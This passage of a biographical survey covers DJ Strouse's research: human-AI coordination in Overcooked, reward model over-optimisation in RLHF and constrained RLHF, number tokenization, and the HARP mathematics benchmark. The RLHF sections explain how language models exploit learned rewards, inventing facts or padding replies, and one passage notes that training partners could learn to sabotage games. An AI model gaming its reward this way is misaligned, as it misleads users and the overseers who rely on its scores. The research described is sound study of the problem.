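Shah and his co-authors favoured the specific approach in 2019, but they also discussed the general one. Their agent might have done well simply because an erratic imitator exposed it to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn the conventions people use. FCP's results were evidence for the general approach, although FCP varied the agent's training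 partners rather than the kitchens.

### Partners who want something else

All the partners in an FCP pool are trained to maximise the game's score, even if some are not yet good at it. Yu, Gao and colleagues showed how this can fail in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In a kitchen where tomato soup took more walking than onion soup, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onions. The resulting FCP agent averaged 15.6 points when paired with a scripted partner that used only tomatoes. In the paper's example of this kind of failure, the agent adds onions to the partner's tomatoes and spoils the soup.

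Yu and colleagues trained half of their pool on hidden rewards, which gave randomly weighted points for events such as picking up a particular ingredient. An agent trained with this pool scored 277.9 with the tomato partner. They also tested it with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. It scored about the same as FCP in the simpler kitchens and higher in harder ones, with 383 points to FCP's 317 in a kitchen with three pots. These results support the 2021 paper's warning about rewards that do not match what people do.

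*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduced CoMeDi, a more systematic way to produce varied partners than using different random seeds. Sarkar and colleagues trained each new partner to score well with itself but badly with the earlier partners, reasoning that two conventions differ in substance only if they don't work together. But a partner can also meet this goal by recognising when it is playing with an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game. To prevent that, they started some games with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, then switched to ordinary self-play without notice.

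### Does human data help after all?

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) challenged the 2021 result most directly, in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Natasha Jaques, who had led the social influence project, was a co-author. The team tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit (one of the original five) and a harder one with two kinds of soup.

Their own method, GAMMA, trains a network to summarise a recorded game as a short list of numbers describing a player's style. New lists produce new partners, including some that blend the recorded styles. The recordings can come from people or from a pool of agents. Another of the agents used maximum entropy population training (MEP), a variant of FCP that rewards the pool for varied behaviour.

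| Agent | Human data in training | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, from the FCP pool | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Behavioural cloning play | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, from the MEP pool and human data | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

*Average score with human partners.*

Behavioural cloning play scored at least twice as high as FCP in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 ranking. Liang and colleagues used a smaller FCP pool, with 24 partners from 8 seeds instead of 96 from 32. But in Strouse and colleagues' tests, using 8 seeds reduced deliveries by only about 14%, so pool size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Other training details also differed.

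The idea of training without human data remained useful after a newer method outperformed FCP. MEP beat behavioural cloning play in Counter Circuit, and GAMMA roughly doubled FCP's score using only data from FCP's pool. The best agent used both simulated partners and human data, a combination Strouse and colleagues had thought might work best.

### Do the original kitchens test coordination?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) questioned the Overcooked benchmark in *OvercookedV2*. When an agent fails with a stranger, it is a true coordination problem only if their conventions clash. The agent may instead fail because the stranger has led it into a situation it never saw in training, such as plates left on several counters.

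To separate the two, they trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen, then ten more whose practice games started from situations that had come up when different agents played together. No agent trained with another, so the agents could not develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself / with others | Varied starting situations: with itself / with others |
|---|---|---|
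| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

Two kitchens hardly tested coordination, since ordinary self-play agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts closed most of the gap. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination. That conclusion seems a little strong for the ring, where 71 points of a 118-point gap remained.

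Their result also suggests a different explanation for FCP's success. Untrained and half-trained partners create many odd situations, which may be why the past versions helped so much more than additional seeds. If so, FCP may have taught agents to cope with unfamiliar situations more than to recognise a partner's conventions. Carroll and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2019 but thought it unlikely. In Gessler and colleagues' replacement game, which adds hidden information and randomness, experience of more situations is not enough.

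### Many kitchens instead of many partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had wanted. They trained an agent by self-play alone in a stream of randomly generated kitchens that excluded the original five. The team included Jaques and Max Kleiman-Weiner, both earlier co-authors of Strouse's.

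They then had 80 people play in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Their agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored significantly higher than FCP agents that had (p < 0.001). It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner's actions partly random and learns to predict what the partner will do. But people rated the new agent more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often.

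FCP scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Each FCP agent had trained in only one kitchen, so this result is little evidence about the value of training with varied partners. It does show that adapting to new people in one kitchen does not teach an agent to do the task in another.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. As in FCP, they built a pool of early, middle and late versions of agents trained with several seeds, but they trained both the pool and the final agent across generated kitchens. The final agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a study published in November 2026, 73 people played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens new to the final agent. The final agent scored significantly higher than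 FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' agent, and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent adjusts to its partner's skill. They used a measure with the same form as the action information in Strouse's 2018 paper, but with the partner's stage of training in place of Alice's goal. The measure was significantly above chance in all five original kitchens. In one situation, the agent left a nearly full pot for a skilled partner to finish, but filled it itself when the partner was a beginner.

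FCP is now a common baseline and no longer one of the strongest methods. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) selected MEP and GAMMA as the strongest rivals for its human study. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also included GAMMA, but not FCP, in their human studies. The idea of practising with imperfect partners has lasted better. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) created such partners in a different way and reported good results with 40 people. It is less clear whether human data still adds anything to the newest methods, because Zhang and colleagues did not test their agent against GAMMA or behavioural cloning play.

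## Language models and the move to OpenAI (2022 to 2026)

The agents in the *Overcooked* experiments learned only from the game. In two papers from 2022, Strouse moved to models first trained on other data. ML Anthology lists Strouse as sixth of nine authors on one and seventh of fourteen on the other, so most of the credit for both belongs to others.

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, led by Allison Tam, took up a problem from Strouse's work on skills, which was how to reward an agent for reaching new places in a video game. Tam and colleagues judged novelty with models pretrained on images and their captions, so the agent earned a bonus for seeing something different in meaning rather than a slightly different view of the same room.

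*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, led by Michael Laskin, used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Laskin and colleagues recorded agents' learning histories, from early failures to later successes, and trained the transformer to predict each action from the preceding history. To predict well, the transformer had to capture how the agents improved. It could then improve at a new task over repeated attempts without any change to its weights.

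### How a learned reward goes wrong

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its replies more useful. People rank alternative replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. In the terms of Strouse's earlier work, the language model is a policy and each token it adds is an action.

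The reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimises its score too heavily, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the replies falls, which is called reward model over-optimisation. For example, the language model may learn to write long-winded replies or invent facts that make it sound expert.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the gold score improves at first, then often gets worse while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

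The standard safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting from the original language model, as measured by KL divergence. InfoBot used a similar penalty, but for departing from the agent's own habits. The KL penalty helps, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that it has not been enough on its own to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward.

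### A limit for each reward

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024), first posted in October 2023, examines what happens when developers add several rewards together. Strouse was third of seven authors. Ted Moskovitz and Aaditya Singh were at University College London's Gatsby Unit, and co-author Anca Dragan had co-written the 2019 *Overcooked* paper that argued for human data.

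Developers combine rewards because each can measure a different quality, and they can retrain one without changing the others. But the rewards may conflict, as when a refusal scores well on a safety model and badly on a helpfulness model. Each reward also stops being a good guide above a different level, which Moskovitz and colleagues called its "proxy point". If training stops when the first reward reaches its proxy point, the others may still be far below theirs.

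None of this is visible in the total score. In the experiments, ordinary training gave the METEOR reward a weight of 0.5 and the intent reward a weight of 1, and the limits were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. A model exactly at both limits has a total of 0.595, but so does a model that scores 0.13 on METEOR, well below the limit, and 0.53 on intent, above the limit.

The test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Given part of a conversation, the model generated the next line. METEOR measures how closely the generated line matches the real one in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

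To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time, without the drift penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. For both rewards, this score rose and then fell. They estimated the best combination of scores by fitting a surface to the data from all the runs and taking its highest point, because the two rewards are correlated and their separate peaks did not give the best combination.

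Their most successful method reverses the roles of the reward and the penalty. Its main aim is to stay close to the original model, and the rewards become conditions that the model must meet. In simplified form, training maximises

−KL + Σ w (r − θ),

where KL is the drift from the original model, r is the average value of a reward, θ is its limit and w is its weight. The sum runs over the rewards. After each round, the algorithm changes every weight in proportion to θ − r, the distance still to go.

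In a hypothetical example with a step size of 2, METEOR has a weight of 0.50 and a limit of 0.23. If the model scores 0.18, it is 0.05 below the limit, and the weight rises to 0.60. If it scores 0.26, the weight falls to 0.44. If the score stays above the limit, the weight eventually becomes negative, and training then pushes the score back down. The actual algorithm also keeps the weights between −1 and 1 for stability.

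They tried three versions with adjustable weights, all based on the common training algorithm PPO.

| Method | Main aim | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | High total reward, with limited drift | None |
| All-PPO | High total reward, with limited drift | At or below its limit |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At or above its limit |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly at its limit |

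μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO let the intent score drift past its limit, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse than the other two, probably because its training was unstable. A fourth new method, which penalised the distance from each limit but used fixed weights, also scored below μ-PPO and ξ-PPO.

When Moskovitz and colleagues set the limits 10% too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. Limits 10% too high led to over-optimisation again. When they trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO held up better than ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights suited only the original training length.

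Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Ten preliminary runs and a final one, at 128,000 steps each, total about 1.4 million steps. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the limits during a single run of 256,000 steps, by testing a few pairs of limits and moving towards the better ones. This performed well, but they cautioned that the range of achievable limits was small here, so the search may have started near a good pair.

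### What the test leaves open

The evaluation score contained no human ratings. It averaged three measures of overlap with the real reply and three related to the variety of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these measures to make over-optimisation appear, not to model human preferences. That is a reasonable way to study the problem, but the experiment shows only that the method can hold rewards at chosen levels and that doing so improves this score, not that people would prefer the replies. Neither of the two rewards came from a model trained on human rankings.

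The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality to set its limits. If people are the judges, developers would have to pause training now and then to collect ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged this and called for tests on more tasks and with more than two rewards. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the average of the policies during training, not the final policy, which a developer would release.

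Others have since approached the problem in different ways. *InfoRM* (2024) applied the information bottleneck, the subject of Strouse's doctorate, to the reward model, so that the model discards features of a reply that are irrelevant to human preferences. The compressed representation also gave a warning signal for over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the constrained method with a learned reward model, which the original test had lacked. It used only one reward model, so the difficulty of balancing several rewards did not arise.

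Over-optimisation is still unsolved. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined it in training that runs in repeated rounds, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward exploitation as a central concern of RLHF. The textbook advises developers to check the final system against fresh human judgments, hostile prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough.

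### How splitting numbers affects arithmetic

Strouse's next paper with Singh, *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), examined how language models process numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a long number into three-digit chunks starting from the left, whereas commas group digits from the right. The difference matters when a sum has more digits than the numbers being added, as in 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536.

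| | Chunks from the left | Chunks from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

When numbers are split into chunks from the right, each chunk of the sum lines up with the chunks of the numbers being added, which does not happen when they are split from the left. Singh and Strouse could not change the models' tokenizer, the program that splits text into chunks, so they put commas in the numbers to make it split them from the right. On 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Both models were the March 2023 versions, and each prompt included eight solved examples.

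Other symbols, such as # and $, worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right, so commas probably didn't help just by making numbers look more familiar. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces, so the benefit probably didn't come from giving the model more tokens to process before it answers.

In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did almost as well when digits were grouped from the left as when they were grouped from the right, provided the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. If the sum was longer than both, accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%. The wrong answers nearly always had the right length and the right first three digits, but a wrong fourth digit. The number of carries made little difference. Singh and Strouse took this pattern as a sign that the model was following a systematic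 but flawed procedure, rather than just loosely matching the problem to examples from its training.

They also found that when the examples in the prompt led the model to rewrite the problem with commas before solving it, it was nearly as accurate as if the commas had been there from the start. So the model could convert between the two formats, but didn't do it unprompted. The commas made less difference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, but more again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presumed to be a smaller model. A decisive experiment would train the same model several times with different ways of splitting numbers, but they considered this too expensive for academic researchers.

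Newer models still have the problem to some extent. *AI-rithmetic*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that the accuracy of frontier models still fell as the numbers got longer. Among three models from 2025, misaligned digits and failed carries together explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The misalignments were often related to tokenization. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, from the 2026 ICML conference, tested three alternatives to the standard tokenization method, including controlled splitting of digits, but none offered a better balance of arithmetic and language ability.

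### A harder mathematics test

Strouse worked with Singh and Moskovitz again on *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of 5,409 problems from US national mathematics competitions. An older benchmark, MATH, had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0% on MATH, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5%.

On HARP, o1-mini had the best overall score, 75.9%. On the 197 hardest problems, it scored 41.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 9.6%, a gap of more than 31 points, compared with 3.5 points on MATH. o1-mini was one of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and the results on the hard problems showed how much that helped.

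These scores show only how models performed in late 2024. Pandit, Xu and colleagues note in *Hard2Verify* that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where they had to write full proofs. *AI-rithmetic* reports that AI has since proved new technical lemmas, small results used in larger proofs.

### The post at OpenAI

Strouse was still at Google DeepMind in February 2024, according to *Tokenization counts*. That paper and the one on constrained RLHF give the company as his affiliation but no team, and *HARP*, from December 2024, gives no affiliation for him. The Hertz Foundation now lists him as a member of technical staff at OpenAI in San Francisco but does not say when he started. He probably moved in or after February 2024.

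According to the foundation, his job there is to improve the reasoning capabilities of frontier models. His last two papers were on a similar subject, and both measured how well language models do mathematics. OpenAI's long list of contributors to o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024, does not include him.

### Statements about alignment

Several research papers Strouse co-authored include statements about aligning AI with people, such as the warning in the 2021 paper on cooperation. The paper on constrained RLHF defines the alignment problem as making language models behave in line with human preferences. It lists bias against marginalised groups, false information and leaks of sensitive data as dangers, and concludes that constrained optimisation "offers an important toolbox for approaching the alignment problem".

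The same paper cites the *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, a short public letter about the risk of human extinction from AI, as one of several references for concerns about safe deployment. The citation doesn't mean that Strouse signed the letter. The paper takes no position on regulation or on how likely a catastrophe is, and neither a paper with seven authors nor OpenAI's public positions can establish Strouse's own views on those questions.
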